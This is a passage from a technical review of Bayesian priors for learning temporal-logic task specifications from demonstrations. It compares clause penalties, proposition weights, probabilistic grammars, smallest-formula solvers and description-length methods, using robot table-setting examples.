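A penalty on each extra clause doesn't guarantee that short formulas are probable as a group, because there are many more long ones. With 20 propositions, a one-blank template such as G(_) gives C(20, N) formulas with N clauses, one for each way to choose N propositions. If each formula has a score proportional to 0.7ᴺ, their combined share of the prior is proportional to C(20, N) × 0.7ᴺ.

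The next table compares this share with the share under the first description of the model, where the procedure draws N from the geometric distribution before choosing the propositions.

| Clauses | Number of formulas | Score of each, relative to one clause | Share of prior under the score | Share when N is drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.03% | 30% |
| 2 | 190 | 0.70 | 0.2% | 21% |
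| 4 | 4,845 | 0.34 | 2.9% | 10% |
| 8 | 125,970 | 0.08 | 17.9% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 125,970 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 0.6% |

Under the score, eight-clause formulas have the largest share of the probability, and formulas with three clauses or fewer have only 1.2% in total. When the procedure draws N first, formulas with three clauses or fewer have 66%. The paper therefore contains two different priors. Under both, a given one-clause formula is more probable than a given eight-clause formula, but the ratio is about 12 to 1 under the score and about 76,000 to 1 when N is drawn first. The second ratio is so much larger because the procedure divides the 2.5% for eight-clause formulas among 125,970 of them.

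For a template with two blanks, which has 400 instances, formulas with 165 clauses get the largest share of the total score. Kim and colleagues gave all seven templates equal weight in their tests, but this doesn't give the templates equal prior probability, because the score doesn't correct for the number of formulas each template can produce. With 20 propositions, each two-blank template has more than 10⁸⁷ times the total prior probability of each one-blank template.

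How much this matters depends on what the learner reports. The MAP formula is the single formula with the highest posterior, so the number of long alternatives doesn't affect it, but that number does affect any statement about the whole distribution, such as the probability that a new trace is acceptable. Suppose five of the propositions are always true, like the one about the earth, and the proposition weights are equal. The rule about blocks A and B then has 31 padded versions that fit exactly as well. Each has a lower posterior than the plain rule, but together they have 13 times the plain rule's posterior. The plain rule is still the MAP formula of this group, though it has only 7% of the group's probability.

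BayesLTL is somewhat vulnerable to this because it finds its answers by sampling. It runs a random walk of 2,000 steps and reports the formulas that appear most often. Most steps propose adding or removing one clause, but with probability 0.2 the walk instead proposes a fresh draw from the prior. The score partly determines whether the walk accepts a proposal. When thousands of similar formulas share the probability, the differences between their counts in such a short walk may be due to chance.

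None of this seems to have done much harm in the benchmark tests, where Kim and colleagues found that the results were robust across a range of settings. This is probably because each problem came with 40 labelled traces, and each misclassified trace divided a formula's likelihood by 99, which eliminated most long combinations whatever the prior. A learner with three demonstrations and no unacceptable examples lacks this safeguard.

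A designer can avoid the problem by setting the total probability for each length and dividing it among the formulas of that length. Another solution is to penalize each clause much more heavily. For one-clause formulas to have the largest share of the probability, the factor per clause would have to be at most about 0.105 with 20 instances and at most about 0.005 with 400.

### Averaging the proposition weights

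Averaging the proposition weights is partly why long formulas have such a large share of the probability. If the weights are equal, the average is 1/20 however many propositions a formula contains, so it does not favour short formulas over long ones. Multiplying the weights would add a factor of 1/20 for each clause of a one-blank template. One-clause formulas would then have 71% of the probability of all non-empty formulas, instead of 0.03%.

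When the weights are unequal, averaging can cancel the penalty on an extra clause. With the example weights, and leaving out the template weight, G c scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. G c ∧ G a scores 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.147, because the heavily weighted a raises the average. The longer formula is about twice as probable as G c, but still less probable than G a alone, which scores 0.35.

Averaging also makes it hard to exclude a proposition. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers could use the weights to restrict explanations to the most important propositions. But a formula that pairs a zero-weight proposition with one of weight 0.5 still gets a weight of 0.25, and the step that adds clauses to an existing formula can propose it. Multiplying the weights would remove every formula that contained a zero-weight proposition. With averaging, the designer has to remove a proposition from the vocabulary to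 exclude it reliably.

With averaging, a rule that mentions one important proposition and several minor ones keeps a reasonable score, whereas multiplication would make it very improbable. This helps when a designer is unsure about the weights, because a bad guess does less harm.

### Who decides which propositions matter

Proposition weights are the only part of either model that can express a belief about a rule's content, such as "this rule is probably about the plate, not the lamp". Template weights and clause penalties concern the rule's form. Kim and colleagues interpret proposition weights as salience, meaning how much a proposition matters in an explanation, and let the designer set them.

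They suggest two sources from automated planning, landmarks and causal links. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every successful plan. A causal link connects an action that brings about a fact to a later action that needs it. In a block-stacking problem, "the arm is holding block A" is a landmark if block A has to move, but the position of a block that doesn't need to move is not. A planner can compute such facts from a description of the problem, so the designer wouldn't have to judge each proposition separately.

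This is risky because what a plan requires can differ from what a person cares about. The arm has to hold the plate to place it, so holding the plate is a landmark of the table task. Putting the plate down before the fork is a preference, which no analysis of physical necessity will reveal. Landmark weights would therefore be better suited to explaining how plans work than to inferring a demonstrator's rules.

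Kim and colleagues list measuring salience as future work and set all the weights equal in their benchmark tests, so those tests provide no evidence on whether unequal weights help. Shah and colleagues' model has no separate proposition weights. The nearest equivalent would be to give each clause its own inclusion probability instead of the common value of 0.8.

One could learn the weights from earlier tasks instead of asking a designer for them, but recent work seems to have learned other things. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a logic for continuous measurements in which the basic statements have importance weights, but those weights are part of the explanation of a given robot's behaviour, not a prior for the next task.

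*FORM* (2025) carries knowledge from one task to another in a different form. Its learner infers a reward machine, a finite-state machine that specifies what an agent is rewarded for. In one experiment, the agent had to visit all the yellow checkpoints. It started the tasks with four and six checkpoints from the machine and behaviour learned with two, and learned them considerably faster than from scratch. This works because the new tasks have the same rule with more objects. Proposition weights would be useful when the new rule is different but concerns the same sort of things.

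A simple way to set the inclusion probabilities would be to count how often each clause appeared in earlier tasks. If "the arm never touches the candle" was part of the rule in nine of ten earlier tasks, a standard estimate of its inclusion probability in the next task is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. If it was part of only one, the estimate is 0.17, and the prior odds would be 5 to 1 against the clause instead of 4 to 1 in favour. The designer could also use these records to estimate the break probability for sets of chains. The method requires earlier tasks with known rules and a shared vocabulary, which a household robot might accumulate over time. For a proposition that has never come up, the estimate is 0.5, and the designer has to decide whether that is reasonable.

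## Grammars and penalties on formula size

The models of Shah and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues assemble formulas from ready-made clauses. A designer who does not want to fix the clauses in advance can use a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building formulas step by step in which each rule has a probability. Every formula that the rules can build then has a prior probability above zero, usually lower for longer formulas. Many non-Bayesian learners search for the smallest formula that fits. This search uses no explicit prior, but under two conditions it finds the MAP formula of a prior that penalises size.

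### Building a formula rule by rule

The grammar below has two propositions, p and q. It starts with a single blank and keeps filling blanks until none are left.

| Fill the blank with | Probability |
|---|---|
| p or q | 0.25 each |
| G _, F _ or ¬ _ | 0.1 each |
| _ ∧ _ or _ U _ | 0.1 each |

A formula's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. G p uses two rules, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The precedence formula ¬q U p ("p occurs, and q does not hold before then") uses four, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.000625. G p is therefore 40 times as probable, whereas a list of templates with equal weights would give "always" and "precedence" the same probability.

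Suppose the designer expects precedence to be common and replaces the grammar's "and" rule with a single rule for precedence, "¬ _ U _", with probability 0.1. The precedence formula then gets 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.00625, and the ratio falls to about 4 to 1, or 3.6 to 1 after adding the 0.000625 from the old route through U and ¬, which still exists. A template thus acts as a shortcut in the grammar, because the formula's probability includes one factor for the whole combination instead of one for each operator.

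Giving up "and" to achieve this is a large loss. On a trace with one step, G, F and U add nothing, so every formula in the new grammar reduces to p, q or a negation of one of them, and none can express p ∧ q. Replacing U instead would lose nothing, since ¬¬p U q means the same as p U q.

In the table example, a grammar of this kind strongly favours leaving the order out. If three propositions share the probability of 0.5, joining ¬f U p to R0 multiplies the prior probability by 0.1³ × (1/6)², or 1/36,000. The size-principle likelihood doubles the odds of R1 with each demonstration, so R1 would overtake R0 only after 16 demonstrations. It would take 12 with a precedence shortcut in place of U, 4 under the forest prior, and 1 under sets of chains.

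### Why generation ends

A grammar that can always add another operator still finishes with probability 1 if filling a blank creates fewer than one new blank on average. In the grammar above, filling a blank creates one new blank with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.2, an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. The expected number of blanks therefore shrinks by 30% each time the procedure fills all the current ones. After ten rounds it is 0.028, so at most 2.8% of formulas are still unfinished. The average finished formula has 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, symbols.

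If the average number of new blanks exceeds 1, some formulas never end. With probabilities of 0.05 for each proposition and 0.3 each for "and" and U, the average is 1.5 and only one draw in six finishes, so the prior probabilities of all finite formulas sum to 1/6 instead of 1. In general, when the two-place operators are more probable in total than the propositions, the share of draws that finish is the propositions' total probability divided by the two-place operators' total.

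This limits how many shortcuts a designer can add. Adding the precedence rule to the original grammar, and taking its probability of 0.1 from the propositions, raises the average number of new blanks from 0.7 to 0.9 and the average number of rules per formula from 3.3 to 10.

### Grammars in models of concept learning

Psychologists used such priors before they were common in work on temporal rules. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) models how people learn a category from labelled examples. In its grammar, a definition is a set of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a list of feature values joined by "and". The model's predictions agreed well with people's judgements in several well-known experiments.

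Goodman and colleagues averaged over all possible settings of the rule probabilities, treating each as equally likely, rather than setting them by hand. This makes a rule that has already appeared in a formula more likely to be used again. In their example, a definition with four conditions on four different features has a prior probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. If two of the conditions use the same feature, the probability rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

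The same averaging needs care with temporal formulas. The grammar for definitions extends each list one item at a time, so generation ends under practically any setting of the rule probabilities. In the LTL grammar, however, both sides of "and" and U can keep growing. In half of all possible settings of its seven rule probabilities, the two-place operators are more probable than the two propositions, so some draws never finish. A designer would have to exclude those settings or rescale the result.

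To allow for errors, the model multiplies the likelihood by e⁻ᵇ for each misclassified example, so a larger b favours accurate rules over short ones. In one set of nine labelled objects, a rule that uses only the first feature classifies seven correctly, and a definition with four conditions classifies all nine. When b is 1, the one-feature rule has a posterior probability of 0.234 and the longer definition is not among the four most probable. When b is 6, the longer definition has a posterior probability of 0.059 and the one-feature rule has 0.027.

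*One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022) uses a grammar prior for learning from sequences. The learner is given only acceptable strings of symbols and infers a short program that could have generated them. It learned many kinds of pattern, including "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's", which neither LTL nor a finite automaton can express. A program can define functions and call them by name, so the learner can build its own shortcuts. An earlier draft, *One Model for the Learning of Language* (Yang, 2017), halves the prior probability for each function, so a shortcut is favoured only if it simplifies the program enough to outweigh that penalty.

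The draft also notes that when the strings come from a finite set, such as one to three a's, a learner that favours short programs needs extra data to rule out longer strings, because a program without a limit is shorter. A size penalty has the same effect on the example from ten Cate and colleagues, in which no set of traces could separate F p from "p holds at one of the first n steps". F p has two symbols, while the alternative has 3n − 2 when written with "or" and "next". The prior therefore favours F p, which is right unless the demonstrator has a deadline.

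*Logical word learning*, which models how people learn kinship terms, cites findings that adults learn logically simple concepts faster and that children prefer simple explanations. These findings concern what people find easy to learn, so they support a size penalty for household or workplace rules only indirectly, on the assumption that people follow rules they could easily have learned. Even for human concepts, Yang and Piantadosi regard the choice of simplicity measure as an empirical question.

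### The smallest formula as the MAP formula

Write |φ| for the size of φ, and suppose that two conditions hold:

1. The prior depends only on size and falls as size grows, so P(φ) = g(|φ|) for some decreasing function g.
2. A formula that misclassifies any labelled trace has a likelihood of zero, and all formulas that classify every trace correctly have the same likelihood, c.

The posterior of a consistent formula φ is then proportional to c × g(|φ|), and the posterior of any other formula is zero. Because g strictly decreases with size, the MAP formulas are exactly the smallest consistent formulas. At least one exists whenever no trace is labelled both acceptable and unacceptable, because a long enough formula can spell out where each acceptable trace differs from each unacceptable one.

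The proof holds for any decreasing g. If one fitting formula has two symbols and another has four, a prior that halves with each symbol favours the first by 4 to 1, and a prior that falls a thousandfold with each symbol favours it by a million to 1, but the MAP formula is the same under both. Using a smallest-formula search therefore implies a preference for short formulas, but it doesn't determine how confident to be in the answer.

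The size-principle likelihood violates the second condition because it favours extra clauses. The grammar above violates the first because its operators and propositions lower a formula's probability by different amounts. A formula with six symbols, five of them one-place operators, has a probability of 0.0000025. One with seven symbols, three of them two-place operators, has a probability of 0.0000039, so the larger formula is more probable.

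In the table example, the search depends heavily on which traces the person rejects. Suppose the learner has the three demonstrations and one rejected trace, in which the robot places the fork, then the plate, then the glass. Using the operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U, the learner can fit these traces with the three-symbol formula X ¬f, which means "the fork is not in place after one step". But this formula wrongly accepts the order glass, fork, plate.

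If the person rejects that order too, no formula with three symbols fits, and exactly two with four symbols do: ¬f U p and G(f → p). Both require the plate before the fork whenever the robot places both. Neither requires the glass, because the person has not labelled any incomplete table unacceptable. Under a size penalty, the learner adds a clause only when it is needed to rule out a rejected trace.

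### What the solvers minimise

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* does not mention a prior. Neider and Gavran look for small formulas because people find them easier to understand. Their learner uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values satisfying a set of constraints, to check whether any formula of size 1 classifies all the traces correctly. It then tries size 2, size 3 and so on, stopping when it finds such a formula. It allows no errors, so it satisfies the second condition of the proof.

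Size here means the number of distinct subformulas, so a repeated part counts once. For example, (p U X q) ∨ X q has seven symbols but a size of five. This corresponds to a prior that does not penalize repetition at all, whereas the model of Goodman and colleagues only reduces the penalty. In the table example, R0 has a size of 8 whether we count symbols or distinct subformulas. The order clause adds five symbols but only three new subformulas, because p and f already appear in R0.

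When some labels are wrong, a formula that fits all of them may have to be long. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021), Gaglione, Neider and colleagues therefore look for a smallest formula that misclassifies at most a share κ of the traces. They use a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy the constraints that encode the logic but can violate those that encode the labels, with a penalty for each violation. Among formulas of the smallest size that works, the solver returns one with the fewest errors.

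Gaglione and colleagues compared this learner with Neider and Gavran's on 148 sets of traces, first with correct labels and then with up to 5% of the labels flipped. Each run had a 15-minute time limit.

| Errors allowed | Average size, correct labels | Average size, flipped labels | Unfinished runs, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SAT) | 3.76 | 5.96 | 124 |
| 0.1% | 3.47 | 4.89 | 130 |
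| 5% | 2.86 | 2.95 | 87 |
| 10% | 2.59 | 2.54 | 40 |

The averages probably cover only the runs that finished, so the rows compare somewhat different sets of traces. But on any given set, a larger allowance cannot make the smallest formula longer. Shortening is a drawback when the labels are correct. The true formula then makes no errors, yet the learner with a 10% allowance returned formulas about a third shorter than the learner with none.

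In Bayesian terms, κ corresponds to an unusual likelihood that is constant up to the threshold and zero beyond it, and the proof above still holds with this likelihood. Suppose there are 20 traces, and a formula with two symbols misclassifies two of them while a formula with three symbols misclassifies none. With κ at 10%, the solver returns the shorter formula. A learner that penalizes each error can choose the longer one. If each correct trace contributes a factor of 0.99 to the likelihood and each error 0.01, and the prior falls tenfold with each symbol, the longer formula's posterior probability is 99²/10, or about 980, times that of the shorter one.

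Raha and colleagues define the same kind of threshold for noisy labels. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, allow no errors and aim for the fewest symbols, but do not guarantee finding the minimum. Their tool, Bolt, lists formulas of up to about eight symbols, then joins them with "and" and "or", keeping only the most accurate combinations of each size. It solved 14,374 of 15,595 benchmark tasks within a minute each. R1 has 13 symbols, too many to reach by listing, but none of its clauses has more than four, so joining short formulas can produce it.

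When joining formulas, Bolt discards one if it finds another that is no larger and correctly classifies at least the same traces. This is safe for finding the MAP formula, because the discarded formula can have neither a higher prior probability nor a better fit than the one kept. It does not work for computing the whole posterior, since the discarded formulas may together have much of the probability.

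Fahim and colleagues also minimise formula size. Their method allows for a set number of wrong truth values in each recorded trace and lets the formula misclassify a share κ of the traces. For example, if at most one value per trace may be wrong, a ten-step trace with three propositions has 31 possible versions, including the recording itself, and the formula has to fit only one of them.

In the first test, the true rule was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X cooling), which means that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. With κ at 25%, the method returned G(cooling → occupied) in three of four runs. This reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature and the delay. In six further tests on common patterns, every formula it returned was shorter than the true one, such as x for F x and ¬x for G ¬x.

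Fahim and colleagues point out that their formulas were mostly closer to the truth than the MaxSAT learner's. But the pattern of errors is to be expected from a size penalty with generous allowances. Each allowance removes evidence against formulas that are too short, and the penalty then selects one of them.

### Size plus surprise

A learner can avoid a fixed threshold by adding the cost of the rule to the cost of the behaviour it fails to predict. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, do this in a method they call DISS. In their experiments, the rules are deterministic finite automata (DFAs), machines with finitely many states that accept or reject traces. Each candidate φ has an energy

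U(φ) = size(φ) + θ × h(φ),

and its posterior probability is proportional to e^(−U(φ)). The size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton's states and transitions. The surprise, h(φ), is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations if φ were the demonstrator's goal. With θ = 1, as in the experiments, e^(−size) is the prior, up to a constant, and e^(−h) is the likelihood.

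The energy is a description length: the number of bits needed to send the rule and then the demonstrations, using short codes for behaviour the rule makes likely. A more complicated rule takes more bits to send but can reduce the bits needed for the demonstrations. For example, if an extra requirement adds 12 bits to the rule and shortens the code for each demonstration by 5 bits, at least three demonstrations are needed to justify including it.

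This sum mixes units, because the size is in bits and the surprise uses natural logarithms. The message length in bits would be size + h/ln 2, which corresponds to θ = 1.44. With θ = 1, DISS penalises complicated rules somewhat more than the coding argument implies.

To calculate the surprise, DISS assumes that the demonstrator prefers actions that help to satisfy the rule but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. This lets it learn from detours. In the test problem, an agent on a grid has to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. The wind pushes it into water, and it then visits a drying tile before recharging. The detour satisfies the simple rule "avoid lava and recharge", so a likelihood that depends only on whether the rule is satisfied would not count the detour as evidence against that rule. Under DISS, the detour is improbable unless the rule requires the agent to dry off before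 recharging.

From one or two demonstrations, DISS found automata with this requirement, and it found low-energy candidates in far fewer steps than a search in order of size. Many automata that the demonstrations did not distinguish had exactly the same energy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also introduced a preference beyond the size penalty by removing blank tiles from the labelled examples and merging repeated colours, which steers the search away from rules that count steps.

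### When a size penalty has no finite total

The probabilities in a prior must add up to 1. Dividing each formula's weight by the total weight ensures this, provided that the total is finite. But if size means the number of symbols, a penalty of e^(−size) on LTL formulas usually gives an infinite total, because the number of formulas can grow faster with size than the penalty shrinks their weights.

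Suppose there are k propositions, u one-place operators and b two-place operators, and let Aₙ be the number of formulas with n symbols. A formula is either a proposition, a one-place operator applied to a formula, or a two-place operator applied to two formulas. If A(x) is the sum of Aₙxⁿ over all n, this gives

A(x) = x × (k + u × A(x) + b × A(x)²).

This is a quadratic equation in A(x). For positive x, the sum is finite up to x = 1/(u + 2√(bk)), where the equation stops having a real solution, and infinite beyond it. The number of formulas of size n therefore grows roughly like (u + 2√(bk))ⁿ, and the total of e^(−size), which is A(1/e), is infinite whenever u + 2√(bk) exceeds e, about 2.72. The total is infinite even with one proposition and one operator of each kind, since u + 2√(bk) is then 3.

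The grammar above has two propositions, three one-place operators and two two-place operators, so its base is 3 + 2√4 = 7, the same growth rate Raha and colleagues report. The next table compares the size penalty with the probabilistic grammar.

| Symbols | Number of formulas | Total of e^(−size) | Total probability under the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.150 |
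| 3 | 26 | 1.29 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 126 | 2.31 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 658 | 4.43 | 0.041 |
| 6 | 3,606 | 8.94 | 0.030 |

Like the many long formulas in BayesLTL, the infinite total affects statements about the whole posterior but not the choice of MAP formula. A program with a limit of six symbols would put 48% of the prior on formulas of exactly six symbols, and a higher limit would move most of the probability to longer ones. Demonstrations do not fix this. For every ψ, φ ∧ ¬(p ∧ ¬p ∧ ψ) means the same as φ, so the number of formulas that fit the demonstrations grows just as fast with length.

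A steeper penalty solves it. In this language, the prior has to fall at least sevenfold with each added symbol. With the 15 propositions of the air-combat exercises, four unary operators and four binary operators, it has to fall at least 19.5-fold.

The designer can also use a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is then at most 1. Writing each operator before its arguments makes LTL formulas prefix-free, because a reader can tell where a formula ends without an end marker. For example, ¬q U p becomes U ¬ q p. Each of the seven symbols fits in three bits, so a formula with n symbols has weight 8⁻ⁿ. These weights sum to 1/2, so doubling them gives a proper prior.

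A probabilistic grammar is equivalent to a code whose symbols have different lengths. A rule with probability 0.25 takes 2 bits and one with probability 0.1 takes 3.3, so G p takes 5.3 bits and ¬q U p takes 10.6. The difference of 5.3 bits makes G p 40 times as probable as ¬q U p under the prior.

The prior in DISS has a finite total because it measures size in bits. At most 2ⁿ codewords have n bits, and each has a weight of e⁻ⁿ, so the total is at most 2/(e − 2), or about 2.8. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues present DISS as a method for any class of rules. If someone applied it to LTL and counted symbols instead of bits, they could still search for the formula with the lowest energy, but they could no longer interpret e^(−U) as a probability.

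## Priors over the wording of a formula and priors over its meaning

A size penalty applies to a formula as written, but a person setting a table does not follow a formula. The person's rule only determines which traces are acceptable, and many formulas can describe the same set of traces. In their paper on DISS, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call a set of behaviours a concept, and an automaton or formula that describes it a representation. Only a representation has a size, so a preference for simple rules is a preference about wording, and its effect on meanings depends on the language used to write the rules.

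### Several wordings for one meaning

When a prior assigns probabilities to formulas, the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the formulas that express it. For example, F G p and G F p both mean "p holds at the last step" on finite traces, and so does p preceded by any longer string of F's and G's that contains both. Six of the eight ways to put three of these operators in front of p therefore have this meaning.

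Adding up the weights of all formulas with the same meaning can change which rule looks most probable. For example, in a small language with only p, F and G, each formula can be given a weight of e^(−size), where size is the number of symbols. The total weight is finite because the language has no two-place operators.

| Meaning | Shortest formula | Probability of that formula | Probability of the meaning |
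|---|---|---|---|
| p at the first step | p | 26% | 26% |
| p at every step | G p | 10% | 15% |
| p at some step | F p | 10% | 15% |
| p at the last step | F G p or G F p | 4% each | 43% |

A trace with p at every step fits all four meanings. If the likelihood is the same for all four, the MAP formula is p, but the most probable meaning is "p at the last step".

A flat prior, which gives every formula the same probability, makes the imbalance worse. With three operators in front of p, it puts 75% of the probability on "p at the last step", and with ten operators it puts 99.8% there. Someone who chooses a flat prior to avoid favouring any rule will still favour rules that have many wordings.

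A prior that is flat over meanings has a different problem, which is that the learner cannot generalise from the demonstrations. In the table example, the plate, fork and glass can go down in six orders, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of permitted orders. The three demonstrations show three different orders, and eight of the 64 sets contain all three. Each of the other three orders belongs to four of those eight sets. If the likelihood depends only on whether a demonstration satisfies the rule, the learner gives each unseen order a 50% chance of being acceptable, the same as before the demonstrations. This happens because the flat prior treats whether one order is acceptable as independent of whether any other is.

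A designer who wants to count each meaning once, but with unequal weights, can convert formulas to automata. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) recounts that every LTL formula on finite traces has a minimal automaton that accepts the same traces. Formulas with the same meaning have the same minimal automaton, apart from the names of its states, so a program can merge those formulas. This is practical for short formulas, but De Giacomo and Vardi note that testing whether one formula implies another is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on all inputs.

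### The choice of operators

After merging duplicates, one must still choose a language in which to measure a formula's size, because the number of symbols depends on which operators are basic. Some versions of LTL treat F and G as basic. Others, such as the one Gupta and colleagues use, define F p as true U p and G p as ¬F ¬p. One could also start from "release" (R) and define G p as false R p.

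| Rule | F and G basic | Written with U | Written with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| p always holds | G p (2) | ¬(true U ¬p) (5) | false R p (3) |
| p never holds | G ¬p (3) | ¬(true U p) (4) | false R ¬p (4) |
| p holds at some point | F p (2) | true U p (3) | ¬(false R ¬p) (5) |

Under a penalty of e^(−size), moving from the first language to the second makes "p always holds" about 20 times less probable relative to a formula whose size stays the same. It also makes "always" more complicated than "never", whereas "always" is the simpler of the two in the first language. "Always" and "at some point" are equally probable in the first language, but "at some point" is 7.4 times more probable than "always" in the second and 7.4 times less probable in the third.

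These differences also arise for realistic rules. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) inferred the rule that DISS later recovered, that after a blue (water) tile, the robot has to visit a brown (drying) tile before a yellow (charging) one. They used operators that refer to the past, such as "once" and "since". Their ten-symbol formula requires that whenever the robot is on yellow and has once been on blue, it has not been on blue since it was last on brown. If each tile has one colour, the formula G(blue → (¬yellow W brown)), which uses operators that refer to the future, means the same and takes seven symbols. The three extra symbols again lower the prior probability by a factor of 20.

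An automaton can take far more bits to describe than a formula with the same meaning. The rule "p held at the tenth step from the end" takes 15 symbols in LTL, or about 60 bits at four bits per symbol. A DFA reads the trace from the beginning, with no indication of which step will be the last, so it has to keep track of the latest ten values of p, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Listing its transitions, as the code in DISS does, would take about 20,000 bits. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula.

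A DFA with two states can accept exactly the traces of even length, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that no LTL formula does. *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* (Roy, Fisman and Neider, 2020) gives the more practical example of an event that happens at every n-th step, such as a cleaning robot having to empty its container on every third round. This rule is easy to state in the Property Specification Language, which is used in industry, but any prior over LTL formulas gives it probability zero.

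### Goodman's riddle for propositions

The propositions raise the same problem as the operators. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated it with the invented colour word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and was observed before some fixed time t, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit those observations equally well. The two statements are also equally short, but they predict different colours for emeralds first observed later. Rejecting "grue" because its definition mentions a time does not solve the problem, because if "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" are the basic words, the definition of "green" mentions a time instead.

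A version of this arises in the table example, where all three demonstrations have four steps. Let e mean "this is one of the first four steps", and let p* be true exactly when p and e have the same truth value. Then p* agrees with p during the first four steps and is its opposite afterwards. Replacing p with p* in R1 gives a formula of the same size that fits all the demonstrations. But a robot that leaves the table empty for five steps and then places only the fork and the glass also satisfies this formula. The definitions are symmetrical, since p is true exactly when p* and e have the same truth value. A learner whose vocabulary is p* and e therefore needs extra symbols to express the sensible rule.

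A good reason for choosing p over p* is that a camera can check whether the plate is in place without a clock, whereas checking p* requires one. But this reason comes from knowledge of cameras and plates, and we cannot derive it from the size penalty. Goodman's own answer was similar. He favoured words that people had already used successfully in predictions.

In practice, the alternatives are seldom as unnatural as p*, which makes the choice harder. The DISS experiments, for example, merge repeated colours. Recording the colour at every step would be just as natural, and it could express a rule such as "spend at most two steps in the water", which the merged description cannot.

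### Does the choice of language cost only a constant?

A well-known reply comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A programming language is universal if any computable procedure can be written in it. The invariance theorem, from the 1960s, is that for any two universal languages there is a constant c such that the lengths of the shortest programs for any object differ by at most c bits. This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter's length does not depend on what follows it.

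If a prior halves with each additional bit, changing the language multiplies the probability of a rule by at most 2ᶜ, and the odds between two rules by at most 2²ᶜ. A fixed factor eventually stops mattering with unlimited data that separate the rules.

The constant is far too large for this to help with only three demonstrations. Suppose each demonstration doubles the odds of the correct rule, as it does for one extra clause under the size-principle likelihood. Even with an unrealistically short interpreter of 20 bits, overcoming a poor choice of language could take 40 demonstrations.

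The theorem also doesn't apply to the languages that specification learners use, because one cannot write an interpreter in LTL. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) show in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* that the future-only and past-only versions of the logic express the same rules on finite traces, yet each can be exponentially shorter than the other, so the length added by switching between them grows with the rule. The added length also grows if the language just leaves out G, because writing G with U takes three extra symbols each time. A rule with five separate "always" clauses about plain propositions then loses a factor of e¹⁵, or about three million, in prior probability. A language in which the learner can define an abbreviation once and reuse it, like the programs of Yang and Piantadosi, would mostly avoid this.

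A designer therefore still has to choose a language despite the theorem, but can run the inference with two or three reasonable sets of operators and propositions. If the inferred rule changes from one set to another, the demonstrations were not enough to determine the rule.

### The smallest formula says almost nothing

When every example is acceptable, a preference for short wording fails in any of these languages, because it selects "true" or a one-state automaton that accepts everything. Removing "true" from the language helps very little. In the table example, no formula with one symbol fits, but six with two symbols do. F p, F f and F g each require one object to be placed at some point, and ¬p, ¬f and ¬g each require one object to be missing at the start.

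Examples of unacceptable behaviour would solve this, but they can be hard to get. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that collecting them for a medical device or a self-driving car could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. They also cite a 1967 result by Mark Gold, which implies that a learner given only acceptable examples cannot be sure of eventually identifying the exact rule if the rule may be any DFA or any LTL formula. Such a learner needs another reason to prefer one fitting rule to another, and the natural place to look is the rules' meaning.

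### The most restrictive rule within a size limit

Roy and colleagues look for a rule that permits as little as possible. Given a set of acceptable traces and a size limit n, their learner returns a formula φ that meets two conditions:

1. φ fits all the traces and has at most n distinct subformulas.
2. No other formula that meets the first condition is strictly more restrictive, meaning that it accepts only some of the traces that φ accepts and no others.

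The learner starts from "true" and keeps looking for a more restrictive formula until none is left within the limit. Without the limit, it would end with a formula that accepts only the given traces.

For the three-step trace with p at every step, the correct answers depend heavily on n. With a limit of two, the definition accepts both G p and X p, although "the plate is always in place" and "the plate is in place at the second step" are very different rules. Neither formula is more restrictive than the other, because a one-step trace with p satisfies only G p, and a trace in which p holds only at the second step satisfies only X p. With a limit of seven, the learner can use G p ∧ X X ¬X p, which accepts only this trace.

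The method is close to a Bayesian one. Suppose that traces have a maximum length, that the prior is flat over all formulas up to size n, and that the likelihood follows Tenenbaum's size principle, so each demonstration has probability 1 divided by the number of traces the formula accepts. Among formulas that fit the demonstrations, a more restrictive one then always has a higher likelihood, so the MAP formula meets both conditions. The size limit is the prior here, and it is a prior over wording.

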